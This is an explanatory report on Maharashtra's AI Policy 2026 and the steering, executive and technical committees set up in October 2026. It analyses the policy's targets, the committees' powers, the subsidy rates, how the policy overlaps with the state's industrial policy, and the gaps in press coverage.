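# Maharashtra's three committees for its AI Policy 2026

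## The AI policy and how it came about

On 28 October 2026 the government of Maharashtra, the Indian state whose capital is Mumbai, issued an order creating three committees to carry out its Artificial Intelligence Policy 2026. A steering committee gives strategic direction. A technical committee screens proposals for AI projects before an executive committee approves subsidies. The public account of the order comes from a report by the news agency PTI, which Free Press Journal published as *Maharashtra Sets Up 3 Panels To Monitor AI Projects, Approve Incentives* (2026).

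The AI policy is about six months older than the committees. It combines subsidies, training, shared computing and internal government rules, with which the state hopes to attract AI business and use AI in its own offices. It is mostly a spending and promotion plan, and press accounts describe no new duties for private AI developers. Its figures use the Indian units lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million).

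### How a state government decides

Each of India's 28 states has its own elected legislature and government. The chief minister leads the state government and chairs its cabinet. Maharashtra's chief minister is Devendra Fadnavis, and the minister responsible for AI is Ashish Shelar, who oversees the Department of Electronics, Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence (the IT and AI department). A career civil servant, the secretary, runs each department day to day under its minister. The chief secretary is the state's most senior civil servant and coordinates the work of all the departments.

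A department usually drafts a policy, sometimes with a panel of outsiders, and the cabinet then approves it. The department puts the decision into effect by issuing a Government Resolution, a written order setting out who is to do what, on what conditions and with what money. Despite the name, the legislature does not vote on these orders, and departments issue them routinely. On 21 September 2026, five weeks before the three committees were formed, Maharashtra's Higher and Technical Education Department used one to set up its own AI and data analytics committee under a university vice-chancellor, according to Prokerala's *Maha govt forms AI, data analytics governance committee for higher education* (2026).

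The legal basis is Article 162 of the Indian Constitution, which extends a state's executive power to the subjects on which its legislature may make laws. A state government therefore does not need a statute for everything it does. In *Ram Jawaya Kapur v. State of Punjab* (1955), the Supreme Court of India allowed the Punjab government to run a school-textbook business that no specific statute had authorised. The court also held that the legislature must approve the funds for such activities, and that the government needs a law to encroach on private rights.

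A Government Resolution can create a committee, instruct departments and set out who qualifies for a subsidy, but it cannot by itself create an offence, levy a tax or override an Act. This limit affects at least one of the AI policy's promises, a full waiver of stamp duty for investors. A state statute imposes this tax on legal documents such as property deeds, and the government can waive it only because the same statute allows it to do so by an order in the official gazette.

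The 6 May issue of CSIS's *States Weekly* (2026), a digest of Indian state policy from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, lists the AI policy as a cabinet decision. It also lists a prisons bill that Punjab's legislature passed unanimously, and two sets of draft labour rules that Maharashtra wrote under national codes, with 45 days for objections and suggestions. Unlike the bill, the AI policy needed no vote by the legislature, and the accounts of it mention no period for public comment. Goa, a much smaller state to the south, released a draft AI policy on the day Maharashtra's cabinet approved its own, and opened the draft to comments from 4 to 15 May, according to Business Standard (2026).

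A case from February 2026 shows how the state ordinarily uses a Government Resolution to administer a law. Maharashtra had once reserved a 5 percent quota for backward classes among Muslims under an ordinance, a temporary law that a state's governor can issue while the legislature is not sitting. The ordinance lapsed in 2014, but officials kept processing the related certificates. The 25 February issue of CSIS's *States Weekly* (2026) reports that the state formally revoked the quota through a Government Resolution. The quota had lacked a legal basis for eleven years by then, and the state used the resolution to tell offices to stop processing the certificates.

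The government can change what one resolution sets up by issuing another, without a debate in the legislature. This makes it easier to keep an AI policy current, and Fadnavis said on the day of approval that the state should update the policy periodically as technologies change. It also gives investors less certainty, though the government is not entirely free to break its promises. In *Motilal Padampat Sugar Mills v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1979), the Supreme Court held a state to a tax exemption it had promised, because a company had built a factory in reliance on it.

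### From the drafting panel to the October resolution

Maharashtra modelled the AI policy on the IndiaAI Mission, which the national government approved on 7 March 2024 with ₹10,371.92 crore over five years, according to Ujiyari's *Maharashtra AI Policy 2026* (2026), a study sheet for civil service candidates. A January 2025 news agency story gives the same sum, rounded to ₹10,372 crore. The Mission funds computing power, a platform of non-personal datasets for startups and researchers, application development, training, and AI startups. By October 2025 the national government was advertising 38,000 GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI models, in *एआई के साथ बदलता भारत* ("India changing with AI", 2025), published by its press office, PIB.

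Work on a state counterpart began in early 2025, when Shelar announced a panel to draft what was then to be the "AI Policy 2025", headed by the director of the state's Directorate of Information Technology. Mumbai Live's *16-member panel to draft state's first-ever AI policy* puts the membership at 16. *Maha govt sets up task force to formulate AI policy* (2025), an IANS story of 17 January carried by Lokmat Times, puts it at 13 and describes a mix of government officials and private-sector experts. Both reports give the same head and task, so they almost certainly describe one panel, though it may have grown or one of the counts may be wrong. Shelar announced a task force on cybersecurity policy alongside the panel.

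At that point, Maharashtra aimed to be the first Indian state with a dedicated AI policy, but drafting took more than a year and other states acted first. Business Standard notes that Odisha had already issued operational guidelines for its AI policy in March 2026, and that Tamil Nadu, Telangana and Karnataka had released policies around AI and information technology over the previous five years. By the time Maharashtra's policy was ready, Shelar was making the narrower claim that the state would be the first with a separate framework for ethical AI.

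The cabinet approved the policy on Wednesday 29 April 2026, at a meeting that Fadnavis chaired. The national broadcaster's News On AIR reported it the same evening in *Maharashtra Government Announces Artificial Intelligence Policy 2026 to Boost Investment and Jobs* (2026).

The cabinet approved the policy on 29 April, but the date of its formal issue is unconfirmed. PTI's October report describes the policy as "announced on May 6", without explaining the date. The IT and AI department may have issued the policy's own Government Resolution that day, a week after the cabinet meeting, since a resolution usually follows cabinet approval, but this is a guess. The broadcaster, the newspapers and CSIS all report the cabinet's April decision, and none of them mentions a resolution in May.

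Either way, the state then had a policy but, as far as the reports show, no committees to decide on its subsidies. At Mumbai Tech Week on 29 May, Chief Minister Fadnavis repeated the policy's main targets and listed AI systems that departments were already running, in areas including farming advice and police investigations (News On AIR, *Maharashtra govt to create AI Innovation Regions across the state*, 2026). The state issued the resolution setting up the three committees (the October resolution) on 28 October, one day short of six months after the cabinet approved the policy.

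### What the policy promises

Press accounts of the policy rely largely on statements the government issued on the day of approval. The fullest account is The Hitavada's *Mah announces AI policy, envisages Rs 10,000 cr investment* (2026). The state aims to attract more than ₹10,000 crore of investment and create more than 1.5 lakh jobs by 2031. It also plans to train two lakh people in AI and develop 50 AI tools and use cases for industry and business, but the reports give no date for these.

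Maharashtra hopes to attract ₹10,000 crore of investment, which is 100 billion rupees, or a little over a billion US dollars at the exchange rate that CSIS used that spring. The figure is easy to mistake for a budget because headlines such as Deccan Chronicle's *Maharashtra Clears ₹10,000 Cr AI Policy* make it look like one, and because it is almost the same size as the IndiaAI Mission's budget, which is public money that the national government has set aside to spend. The clearest public commitment of state money in the announcement is ₹250 crore, half of a ₹500 crore venture fund for AI startups, with private industry to supply the rest. The subsidies will cost extra, but the reports give no total.

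The jobs target is vague. Shelar called large-scale employment the policy's primary objective, and the government release behind Lokmat Times' *AI policy aims to position Maharashtra at forefront of digital-technology landscape* (2026) gives a figure of about 1.5 lakh "AI-based jobs". The cabinet statement refers to "employment opportunities", which could include many other jobs. None of the accounts explains how the state will count the jobs or distinguish those the policy creates from those that would have appeared in Mumbai anyway. They also do not compare the figure with the number of jobs AI may eliminate, although Fadnavis said at the same time that AI would reshape about 70 percent of jobs in the coming years.

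The policy has seven "pillars". The Hitavada's account does not number the fourth, but small firms come between the third and the fifth:

1. **Computing:** at least 2,000 GPUs, on a shared service that government departments can use.
2. **Local data:** datasets in Marathi (the state's main language), regional dialects and tribal languages, and an exchange for sharing data.
3. **Skills:** a Maharashtra Centre for Advanced AI Training, which industry and universities will run together.
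4. **Small firms:** help with the cost of adopting AI for 5,000 micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs), and a central hub of AI tools.
5. **Startups:** 12 incubators across the state, with grants for young companies.
6. **Centres of Excellence:** six of them, for health, agriculture, education, urban development, Marathi language and culture, and finance and revenue.
7. **Ethics:** a permanent framework for ethical AI, with a yearly "AI readiness audit" of every government department.

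Hindusthan Samachar's *Maharashtra announces its AI policy* (2026) places five "AI Innovation Cities" under the first pillar. Alongside the pillars, the policy offers incentives for industrial investors, including a subsidy on what firms spend on buildings and machinery.

Like the policy, the national IndiaAI Mission covers computing, datasets, skills and startup funding. The state's 2,000 GPUs would add about 5 percent to the 38,000 that the national government advertised in 2025. The Marathi data and the audit of state departments are more specific to Maharashtra. Fadnavis said the essence of the policy was to make Maharashtra a "Reference State" for the Mission in ethical AI, which roughly means a model for other states.

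### Errors in the press accounts

Some published figures are wrong. Kaur (2026), in *1.5 Million Jobs & Startup Boost by 2031*, reported 15 lakh jobs, ten times the official target. The cabinet statement and the chief minister's speech in May both give 1.5 lakh, and the investment target also fits that figure better. It works out to about ₹6.7 lakh (roughly 7,000 dollars) per job, which is already modest for a technology industry, whereas 15 lakh jobs would reduce it to about 700 dollars each. Hindusthan Samachar splits the ₹500 crore venture fund into two halves of ₹2,500 crore, where the other accounts have ₹250 crore.

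A more serious confusion is over which of two cabinet decisions a World Bank loan supports. On 29 April the cabinet approved both the AI policy and MAGESTIC, an electricity scheme to strengthen the grid and add storage for renewable power. Lokmat Times' *Maha Cabinet clears AI policy, green energy usage capacity strengthening project* (2026) covers both and correctly attaches the loan to the electricity scheme. SolarQuarter's *Maharashtra Approves AI Policy 2026 With MAJESTIC At Core Of Innovation Push* (2026) merges them, presenting the grid project as an AI centre central to the policy. CSIS lists MAGESTIC under energy and the AI policy under industrial policy. None of the accounts that treat the two separately reports any World Bank money for the AI policy.

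### Who was to run it

In April the state announced a new "Maharashtra AI Mission". Mhamunkar (2026), in *Maharashtra Approves AI Policy 2026 Targeting ₹10,000 Cr Investment*, describes it as a nodal body, the Indian administrative term for the office that leads on a subject and through which the others work. The April accounts do not state who would head it, how many staff it would have or whether it would decide on subsidies. PTI's report of the October resolution does not mention the Mission, but it does state that a committee under the secretary of the IT and AI department now has the power to approve incentives. The three committees may be the Mission's governing structure under another name, or they may supervise a Mission that the state has still to set up.

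## The three committees and their powers

PTI's dispatch on the October resolution is little more than 200 words long, and Free Press Journal carried it straight from the agency's feed. Deccan Chronicle's *Maharashtra Govt Sets Up 3-Tier Panels to Oversee AI Policy, Approve Incentives* (2026) followed within the hour, but it is the same dispatch, not independent confirmation. Maharashtra's departments normally post their full resolutions in Marathi on a state website, and the complete text probably includes some details missing from PTI's summary.

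PTI gives these particulars:

| | Steering committee | Executive committee | Technical committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Head** | Chief secretary | Secretary of the IT and AI department | Not reported |
| **Other members** | Senior officials from seven policy areas | Not reported | Not reported |
| **Work** | Sets direction, oversees the policy | Approves subsidies, coordinates shared projects, arranges partnerships | Screens proposals, recommends suitable ones, monitors approved projects |
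| **Timetable** | Meets at least every six months | Reviews progress every quarter | Not reported |

### The steering committee

The chief secretary heads the steering committee. Rajesh Agrawal held that post in November 2026, according to Swarnim Pradesh's Hindi article "AI and modern technology in administration for a developed Maharashtra" (2026). PTI mentions no power to approve subsidies or other spending. The committee's strength lies in the seniority of its head, because much of what the policy promises depends on the secretaries of finance and revenue, and the secretary of the IT and AI department cannot give them orders.

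The state's half of the startup fund and all of the subsidies depend on the finance and planning departments. The finance department prepares the yearly budget that the legislature votes on, and other departments generally need its agreement before they commit to new spending. The planning department divides the budget for development schemes among departments and districts. If the executive committee approves a subsidy with no money budgeted for it, the firm does not get paid.

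The revenue department manages government land and land records, and its stamps office collects stamp duty. Investors will depend on it for the stamp duty waiver, and possibly for sites in the five planned AI Innovation Cities. Some of the land could instead come from the Maharashtra Industrial Development Corporation, a state body under the industries department that owns industrial estates.

The industries department also has long experience of subsidising firms, including IT firms. It issued the state's IT policy in June 2023 and another IT resolution in October 2024. A gazette notification of 22 June from the Government of Maharashtra (2026) cites both resolutions as background to an order under the Maharashtra Electricity Duty Act, which governs the state's tax on electricity use. A single Industries, Energy, Labour and Mining Department issued the notification, although PTI lists industries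 and energy separately. As with stamp duty, the state can grant relief from electricity duty only through an order under the Act. The June notification came almost three years after the 2023 policy, though the state may have issued others in between.

The energy officials also matter because they oversee the state-owned companies that transmit and distribute power, though an independent regulator sets the tariffs. A large private data centre can need a hundred megawatts or more, and its investors will want a date for the grid connection before they commit. The policy's own 2,000 GPUs would need far less. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, a common choice for AI work, draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 2,000 GPUs would need about 2.5 megawatts before cooling.

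The last two areas, higher and technical education and skills, cover people. The higher and technical education department is responsible for the public universities and engineering colleges, and already has its own AI programme. *Maharashtra Launches ‘CM-SRISTHI’ Scheme To Boost AI, Quantum Computing, Semiconductors* (Mhamunkar, 2026) describes a five-year research scheme, running to 2030-31, under which public universities will open Schools of Technology and major institutions will host new Centres of Excellence. The AI policy also includes plans for six Centres of Excellence, so the two departments could easily end up paying for similar things. The skills department runs the state's vocational training institutes, so it is the obvious partner for training two lakh people. It also houses the state's startup agency, which is relevant to the policy's target of 12 incubators.

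PTI's list omits some departments that the policy needs. The policy plans Centres of Excellence for health, agriculture, urban development, and Marathi language and culture, but PTI names no official from any of those fields. It also doesn't name the home department, which is responsible for the police, who already use AI in investigations. The list may be partial, since PTI wrote that the committee will "include" officials from the seven areas, and a chief secretary can usually invite others to a meeting. If the list is complete, the committee has most of the departments that supply money, land and power, but few of those that will use the AI.

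PTI mentions no ministers among the members. As reported, this is a committee of civil servants, and political decisions, such as changing the policy itself, would still have to go to the cabinet.

The committee must meet at least once every six months. Counting from the date of the resolution, its first meeting is due by 28 April 2027, a day short of a year after the cabinet approved the policy. At that minimum rate, it would meet ten times before the end of 2031, the deadline for the investment and jobs targets. That is often enough to set priorities and settle long-running disputes between departments, but too seldom to help a particular firm get land or a power connection, unless the chief secretary handles such requests between meetings.

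### The executive committee

The executive committee has the most concrete power of the three, since it approves incentives and subsidies. Its head runs the IT and AI department, which the cabinet agreed to create on 7 April 2026, 22 days before it approved the AI policy. In the same decision, the cabinet turned the state's Information Technology Directorate, whose director had led the drafting of the policy, into a commissionerate, according to News On AIR's *Maharashtra Cabinet approves new department for Electronics IT and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A commissionerate carries out a department's programmes, while the secretary's office handles policy and approvals.

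Mhamunkar (2026), in *Maharashtra Cabinet Approves Dedicated Department Of Electronics, IT And AI*, puts the department's cost at ₹133 crore a year. Mhamunkar mentions both 427 "cadre posts" and more than 800 posts, probably because the larger number includes staff outside the new specialist IT cadre. For 800 posts, ₹133 crore is about ₹17 lakh (about $18,000) each, a plausible cost for a government employee. This suggests that the money pays for staff and that the subsidies will need a separate budget.

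Giving this department the decision is a change from the 2023 IT policy, which the industries department issued. Industries and finance both have seats on the steering committee, but PTI does not report that either has one on the executive committee. If finance officials sit on the executive committee, they can object to a subsidy before the committee approves it. Without a seat, they would learn of each commitment afterward, and their main control would be the size of the yearly budget.

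PTI reports no upper limit on what the committee can approve. Governments often let officials approve small sums and send large ones to a more senior body. Maharashtra may have done the same, with the steering committee or the cabinet deciding on the biggest projects, but PTI mentions no such step. It is also unclear whether the committee can adjust the terms of a subsidy for one investor or only decide whether a firm qualifies for the terms in the policy.

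The committee will also coordinate AI projects that involve several departments and "facilitate partnerships" with AI companies and research institutions, which could mean anything from introductions to formal agreements. Officials who seek an AI company as a partner may later have to decide on its application for a subsidy, which is an awkward combination of roles. Many investment agencies have the same problem, and they usually manage it with rules on declaring interests and with published criteria. PTI mentions neither, though the resolution or the policy may contain them.

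Partnerships do not seem to include government purchases of AI, judging by the best-documented recent case. Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Clears ₹11.26 Cr Sarvam AI Deployment For Govt Departments* describes a separate Government Resolution on a purchase from Sarvam AI, an Indian developer of language models. The state is buying Indus, an AI workspace that drafts documents and searches files, for about 2,500 officials. A "High-Power Committee" under the chief secretary cleared the deal, the IT and AI department pays for it, and the commissionerate carries it out. The state may have approved this purchase before the executive committee existed, so later purchases could follow a different process. For now, the chief secretary heads at least two committees with a say over AI, including the one that cleared the Sarvam deal, which is not among the three in the October resolution.

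The executive committee must review progress every quarter, so its first review should fall by the end of January 2027. PTI does not report how often the committee will meet to decide on proposals. If it decided on them only at the quarterly reviews, a firm that just missed one would wait three months for the next.

### The technical committee

PTI describes the technical committee's work in two sentences and doesn't say who heads it or sits on it. The committee checks proposals for "technical compliance and eligibility". Eligibility presumably means that the applicant is the kind of firm, and the project the kind of spending, that the policy supports. Technical compliance is less clear. It might mean that a system meets security and data standards, that the equipment on the invoice suits the stated purpose, or that the project involves AI at all. That last check matters because a subsidy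 for AI gives every software company a reason to describe its product as AI.

The technical committee can only recommend suitable proposals to the executive committee, not approve them. It may have more power over rejections. If the executive committee sees only the recommended proposals, an unfavourable technical finding is enough to reject a proposal without the more senior officials considering it. PTI does not report whether the executive committee also receives a list of the rejected proposals.

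The technical committee monitors projects after approval. Its members will already know the proposals well, which should help them notice when a firm builds something other than what it described. But they will also be checking projects they recommended, and may be slow to report that their own advice was poor. This matters more if the members are the department's own engineers, who would be monitoring projects for the secretary who approved them. Including professors or outside auditors would make the committee more independent and possibly add expertise, which the state has to compete with industry to hire.

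### The online portal

The October resolution also provides for an online portal. The body of the PTI dispatch describes its purpose only as helping to implement the AI policy, while the summary above the article in Free Press Journal describes it as supporting "AI adoption across departments". These purposes could require quite different websites. A portal for implementing the policy might take subsidy applications from firms and let them track their progress. One for AI adoption might let government offices find approved tools and share what they have built. Neither description mentions applications, and PTI gives no launch date, operator or web address.

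The state launched or extended several other online services around the same time. Another Swarnim Pradesh article in Hindi, "AI and digital systems will increase administrative transparency in Maharashtra" (2026), also of 28 October, covers four of them:

- MahaIndus, a secure AI platform that is probably the state's version of Sarvam's Indus
- MahaDBT 2.0, a new version of the site through which the state pays benefits to individuals
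- Aaple Sarkar 2.0, a new version of the site for certificates and other public services
- new services on MAITRI, the state's single point of contact for industrial investors

MAITRI already deals with the kind of company that would apply for an AI subsidy, so the state could use it to handle these subsidy applications instead of building a new system, though there is no report that the state plans to do so.

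### What the reports leave out

PTI's account leaves out much that would help someone apply for a subsidy or check how the state awards subsidies. It does not name the technical committee's members or mention outside experts on any of the three committees. It also mentions no spending limits, deadline for decisions, way to appeal a rejection, or duty to publish decisions.

Some of these gaps are probably in PTI's report and not in the state's resolution. Maharashtra's resolutions can be very specific, and news reports sometimes include the detail. When the Higher and Technical Education Department set up its own AI committee in September, Prokerala listed each member, including a systems analyst and a statistical officer. Outlook Business gave enough detail about the Sarvam purchase to calculate the first-year price. Access for 2,500 users at ₹1,200 a month costs ₹3.6 crore, setup and maintenance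 add ₹1.17 crore, and 18 percent tax brings the total to ₹5.63 crore, the figure in that resolution. The October resolution very likely lists the members of each committee, at least by post. It is harder to guess whether it also covers deadlines and appeals, because a state may leave these to later guidelines.

India's Right to Information Act of 2005 fills part of the gap. It requires public bodies to publish details of their committees, including whether the public can see the minutes. They must also publish how they run subsidy programmes, including the amounts and the beneficiaries. The Act lets officials withhold commercial secrets, so a company's full proposal would probably stay private even if the size of its subsidy were published.

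Maharashtra's Right to Public Services Act of 2015 could give firms a deadline for subsidy decisions and a right of appeal, but only if the IT and AI department chooses to list those decisions as a service under the Act. Otherwise, a rejected firm could still ask the department to reconsider or go to the Bombay High Court. The court would review whether the officials had acted lawfully and fairly, but would not normally decide whether the project deserved the money.

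### Since the resolution

None of the three committees is confirmed to have met so far. In early December 2026 the steering committee was still in its first six months and the executive committee in its first quarter, so this is no sign of delay. The chief secretary spent all of 5 November with officials in Pune and urged them to use AI, but Swarnim Pradesh describes the event as a training workshop for district planning officers and younger members of the Indian Administrative Service, the country's senior civil service.

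On 4 December, Prahaar reported ₹24 crore in funding for three AI centres of excellence, in Navi Mumbai, Pune and Nagpur, in the Marathi article "AI revolution gains momentum in Maharashtra" (2026). These may be the first of the six centres in the AI policy, although the policy divides its centres by subject and the article identifies these only by city. It is unclear who approved the money. The executive committee may have, but PTI describes its spending power as covering incentives and subsidies, and a centre that the state itself pays for may need approval from another body.

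## How a subsidy proposal is decided

Under the AI policy, a firm can ask for help with a new building, its electricity bill or its patent fees, and a startup can ask for a grant. According to the PTI dispatch in Free Press Journal, all proposals for incentives and subsidies go from the technical committee to the executive committee. The government announced the rates in April, and the newspapers report the same figures for almost all of them.

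### What the state offers

The Hitavada and Deccan Chronicle between them give these terms:

| Incentive | What it pays for | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital subsidy** | Buildings, machinery and other lasting assets (fixed capital investment) | 20% of the spending |
| **Stamp duty** | The tax on documents such as property deeds | Full remission |
| **Electricity** | A discount on each unit, or kilowatt-hour | ₹2 per unit for ten years |
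| **Patents** | The cost of obtaining them | ₹8 lakh for domestic patents, ₹10 lakh for international ones |
| **Certification** | The cost of getting certified | ₹25 lakh |
| **Exhibitions** | Rent at international exhibitions | ₹25 lakh |
| **AI adoption** | The cost of introducing AI, for 5,000 MSMEs | 20% of the cost |
| **Startup grants** | Support for young AI companies | ₹1 crore, or ₹1.25 crore if women lead the company |
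| **Venture fund** | Investment in AI startups | ₹500 crore in total, half of it from the state |

The capital subsidy favours firms that own their equipment. A company that buys servers can presumably count them as machinery, while one that rents computing power from a cloud provider has much less to claim for. This fits poorly with the policy's main purpose, which its minister says is jobs, because the firms with the most machinery often employ few people. In May 2026 the state approved industrial projects worth ₹89,731 crore that it expected to create nearly 20,000 direct and indirect jobs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Maharashtra Government Approves Rs 89,731 Crore Mega Projects in High-Tech Sectors* (2026). That is about ₹4.5 crore of investment per job, on which a 20 percent subsidy would be ₹90 lakh. Those projects included coal gasification and solar modules, so they are an extreme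 case, but a large data centre is more like them than like a software office.

The electricity discount could be the most expensive promise in the policy, because the press accounts give no upper limit on what one firm can receive. A data centre drawing a steady 100 megawatts would use 876 million units a year. With a discount of ₹2 a unit, it would receive about ₹175 crore a year and ₹1,752 crore over ten years, which is seven times what the state is putting into the venture fund. The full policy may well set a maximum or exclude such large users, since the finance department seems unlikely to accept an open-ended commitment on this scale.

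Newspapers disagree on how much assistance startups led by women can receive. The Hitavada reports a limit of ₹1.25 crore "and an additional 25 percent financial assistance", which is probably the same benefit described twice, since ₹1.25 crore is 25 percent more than the ordinary limit of ₹1 crore. Deccan Chronicle reports additional assistance of up to ₹2.5 crore, which is probably a misplaced decimal point, since the extra 25 percent is ₹0.25 crore (₹25 lakh).

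Unlike a grant, which a startup keeps, a venture fund normally buys shares in a company in the hope of selling them later at a profit. The state could therefore recover its ₹250 crore, or lose it. According to Hindusthan Samachar, the policy also aims to help create at least one AI "unicorn", a private startup worth a billion dollars or more. Who will run the fund has not been reported. In India such funds usually have a professional manager, registered with the securities regulator, who chooses the companies. If this one does too, the executive committee will have little involvement in individual investments.

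The AI adoption subsidy is open to larger firms than its name suggests. Under the 2025 industrial policy, a medium enterprise can have up to ₹125 crore invested in machinery and equipment, a limit that comes from the national law on MSMEs, according to PwC's *Government of Maharashtra notifies the Industries, Investment and Services Policy 2025* (2026). But 62.12 lakh of the state's 63.85 lakh registered MSMEs were micro enterprises in December 2025, according to *Maharashtra State MSME Policy* (2026), a guide from ICAI, India's accountancy institute. Support for 5,000 MSMEs would reach fewer than one in a thousand.

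### What one firm could receive

Take a hypothetical firm that invests ₹50 crore in buildings and machinery for AI work and uses 4 million units of electricity a year. At the maximum rates, and before any caps, it could receive:

- **Capital subsidy:** 20 percent of ₹50 crore, which is ₹10 crore.
- **Electricity subsidy:** ₹2 on each of 4 million units, which is ₹80 lakh a year, or ₹8 crore over ten years.

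The total of ₹18 crore is 36 percent of the investment. It is worth somewhat less than ₹18 crore to the firm today, because the state pays the electricity subsidy over ten years. If the firm could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, ten yearly payments of ₹80 lakh would be worth about ₹4.9 crore today. The capital subsidy would then be worth about twice as much as the electricity subsidy, if the state paid it promptly.

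The smaller refunds, for patents, certification and exhibitions, would hardly matter to this firm, because they total at most ₹68 lakh if each limit applies once per company. But a startup with ten employees might file an international patent only if it could get these refunds.

### Combining the AI policy with the industrial policy

The same firm might also qualify under the state's general industrial policy, the Maharashtra Industries, Investment and Services Policy 2025, which the state issued on 31 December 2025 and which runs for five years. A summary by the advisory firm Grant Thornton, *Maharashtra Industries, Investment and Services Policy 2025* (2026), lists many of the same benefits, mostly on less generous terms. The industrial policy sorts talukas, the subdivisions of a district, into groups from A, the most developed, to D+, with further categories below that for the areas most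 in need of industry.

| | AI policy | 2025 industrial policy, for MSME manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital subsidy** | Up to 20% of fixed capital investment | 20% of eligible investment in selected sectors, up to ₹25 crore in total and ₹5 crore a year |
| **Stamp duty** | Full remission | Half in groups A and B, full remission elsewhere |
| **Electricity** | ₹2 per unit for ten years | ₹1 per unit for three years, up to ₹1 crore, in group D and less developed areas |
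| **Domestic patents** | Up to ₹8 lakh | Up to ₹2 lakh |
| **International patents** | Up to ₹10 lakh | Up to ₹10 lakh |

For a firm in or near Mumbai or Pune, the AI policy is better in almost every respect. But the industrial policy has one large benefit that is absent from accounts of the AI policy. The state refunds its share of the goods and services tax on a manufacturer's first sale of eligible products inside Maharashtra. A company that assembles servers for local customers could gain a lot from this, but one that sells software to clients in Delhi or London would gain nothing, because the refund covers only products delivered within the state.

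Grant Thornton also reports the main limit on combining the two, which is that an industrial unit's incentives "from all departments" cannot exceed 100 percent of its fixed capital investment. The hypothetical firm's limit is ₹50 crore, so after taking ₹18 crore under the AI policy, it could still receive up to ₹32 crore more.

However, the industrial policy sets lower ceilings by area, and for an MSME in group A the ceiling is 30 percent of the investment, or ₹15 crore for this firm. The firm's total depends on how officials read the rules. If they count AI incentives toward the lower ceiling, the firm gets only ₹15 crore of its ₹18 crore and can claim nothing more. If they count them only toward the 100 percent limit, the firm could take the full ₹18 crore and, with enough eligible sales, up to ₹15 crore more under the industrial policy, for a total of up to ₹33 crore.

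Grant Thornton lists the 100 percent limit under manufacturing, so it may not apply in the same way to a firm that sells AI services. PwC reports an exception for very large service projects in smaller cities, which can receive up to 120 percent of their investment if a High Power Committee and a cabinet sub-committee approve.

The accounts don't make clear whether a firm could claim both capital subsidies on the same machine. Together they would cover 40 percent of the price, and governments usually forbid such double claims. ICAI writes only that sector policies "may operate alongside or in addition to" the industrial framework. EY's *Strengthening Maharashtra’s industrial ecosystem through targeted incentives* advises applicants to watch for the industrial policy's operative guidelines and to compare the sector policies before choosing.

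The choice may involve more than two policies. The Hitavada's *Mah Cabinet clears medical Cyclotron project, Unmanned Systems Policy 2026* (2026) reports that on 16 June 2026 the cabinet approved incentives for makers of drones and other unmanned vehicles, and that the IT and AI department also manages these incentives. A company building drones that navigate by AI could plausibly apply under all three policies.

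### From application to payment

PTI's account covers the middle of the process but not the beginning or the end:

| Step | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Application** | An online portal will help implement the policy | Whether firms apply through it, and what they must submit |
| **Screening** | The technical committee checks eligibility and technical compliance | The criteria |
| **Recommendation** | The technical committee sends suitable cases to the executive committee | Whether it also recommends an amount |
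| **Approval** | The executive committee approves incentives and subsidies | How it chooses a rate below the maximum |
| **Conditions** | Nothing | Deadlines for building, hiring requirements, repayment if the project fails |
| **Payment** | Nothing | Who checks the bills, and when the firm gets its money |
| **Monitoring** | The technical committee monitors approved projects | For how long, and with what penalties |

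The missing steps may resemble those in the industrial policy. ICAI says that policy sets deadlines for completing the investment and requires 80 percent of direct employees to be local people. Under its earlier schemes, the state also asked firms to show "effective steps", such as taking possession of land or premises. The industrial policy limits payments to ₹5 crore a year, so a firm owed ₹25 crore would wait at least five years to receive it all. If the AI policy works in a similar way, the state will pay an approved firm only after the firm has spent its own money, and the firm will need to borrow in the meantime.

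Stamp duty raises a different timing problem. A firm normally pays it when buying or leasing land, often one of its first steps. A firm without approval by then will have to pay the duty and seek a refund, or delay the purchase until the committees have decided. The electricity discount creates a problem later. A plant that opens in 2031 could claim it until 2041, so someone will have to check meter readings long after the policy's targets have expired.

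An audit of the state's industrial land shows why monitoring matters. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined the Maharashtra Industrial Development Corporation's performance between 2014 and 2021. It found that 3,053 of the 3,284 plots the corporation had allotted in one industrial area near Mumbai were "lying unutilised", according to Rediff's *CAG Report*, a PTI story from December 2023. That share is so high that it may include working factories with some spare land. Still, these companies had already received something valuable from the state, which had trouble making sure they used it.

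### How many proposals there could be

The committees could face a heavy workload from the smallest awards. The accounts give no deadline for helping 5,000 MSMEs. If the state means to do it by the end of 2031, like the investment and jobs targets, it will have to make about 80 awards a month from November 2026, or roughly four every working day, and also process the applications it rejects. The state may hand these cases to district offices or another body.

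If the executive committee decides these proposals only at its quarterly reviews, it will have about 240 to decide each time. Senior officials can't study that many in an afternoon, so they would probably approve the technical committee's list as a whole. The technical committee's screening would then determine which proposals are approved.

Many of the awards would also be small. A shop that spends ₹5 lakh on AI software to manage its stock would receive at most ₹1 lakh, a little over $1,000, and a thorough technical review could easily cost the state more than that. A list of approved products would be cheaper. The policy already includes plans for a central platform called the Maha AI Tools Hub, and the state could pay a fixed share of the price of any product listed there without examining each purchase.

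The state could also automate some of the checks. PwC reports that the 2025 industrial policy promises "AI-enabled approvals" and blockchain verification of documents on MAITRI, the state's website for investors. These tools would suit claims where an official only has to match an invoice to a registered firm, but would help less in deciding whether an unfamiliar product deserves an AI subsidy.

### Unpaid claims

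Even an approved subsidy may arrive late. In 2018, The Hindu reported that Maharashtra owed industrial firms ₹1,300 crore under two incentive schemes that had run since 2013, about two-thirds of the ₹1,933 crore it had paid out in 2016-17. When Fadnavis, who was also chief minister then, reviewed the schemes that March, he heard that the treasury was short of cash, but a finance official blamed the industries department for sending claims late.

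The AI policy could easily run into the same trouble, because one department will approve the subsidies and another will control the money. A former president of a regional chamber of commerce told The Hindu that firms include the expected aid in their cash flow a year ahead, and that late payment hurts their plans to expand. Late payment also makes the subsidy less effective for the state, because a company that doubts it will be paid won't build a plant for the subsidy, but the state still owes it the full amount if it builds one anyway.

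The AI subsidies should be affordable. If all ₹10,000 crore of the investment the state hopes for went into fixed capital and received the maximum 20 percent subsidy, the capital subsidies would cost ₹2,000 crore, or ₹400 crore a year over five years. PRS, a research institute that studies India's legislatures, puts the state's budgeted spending for 2026-27 at ₹769,467 crore, so this would be about 0.05 percent of the budget. However, the ₹1,300 crore backlog was also small relative to the budget, and firms still had to threaten a protest over it.

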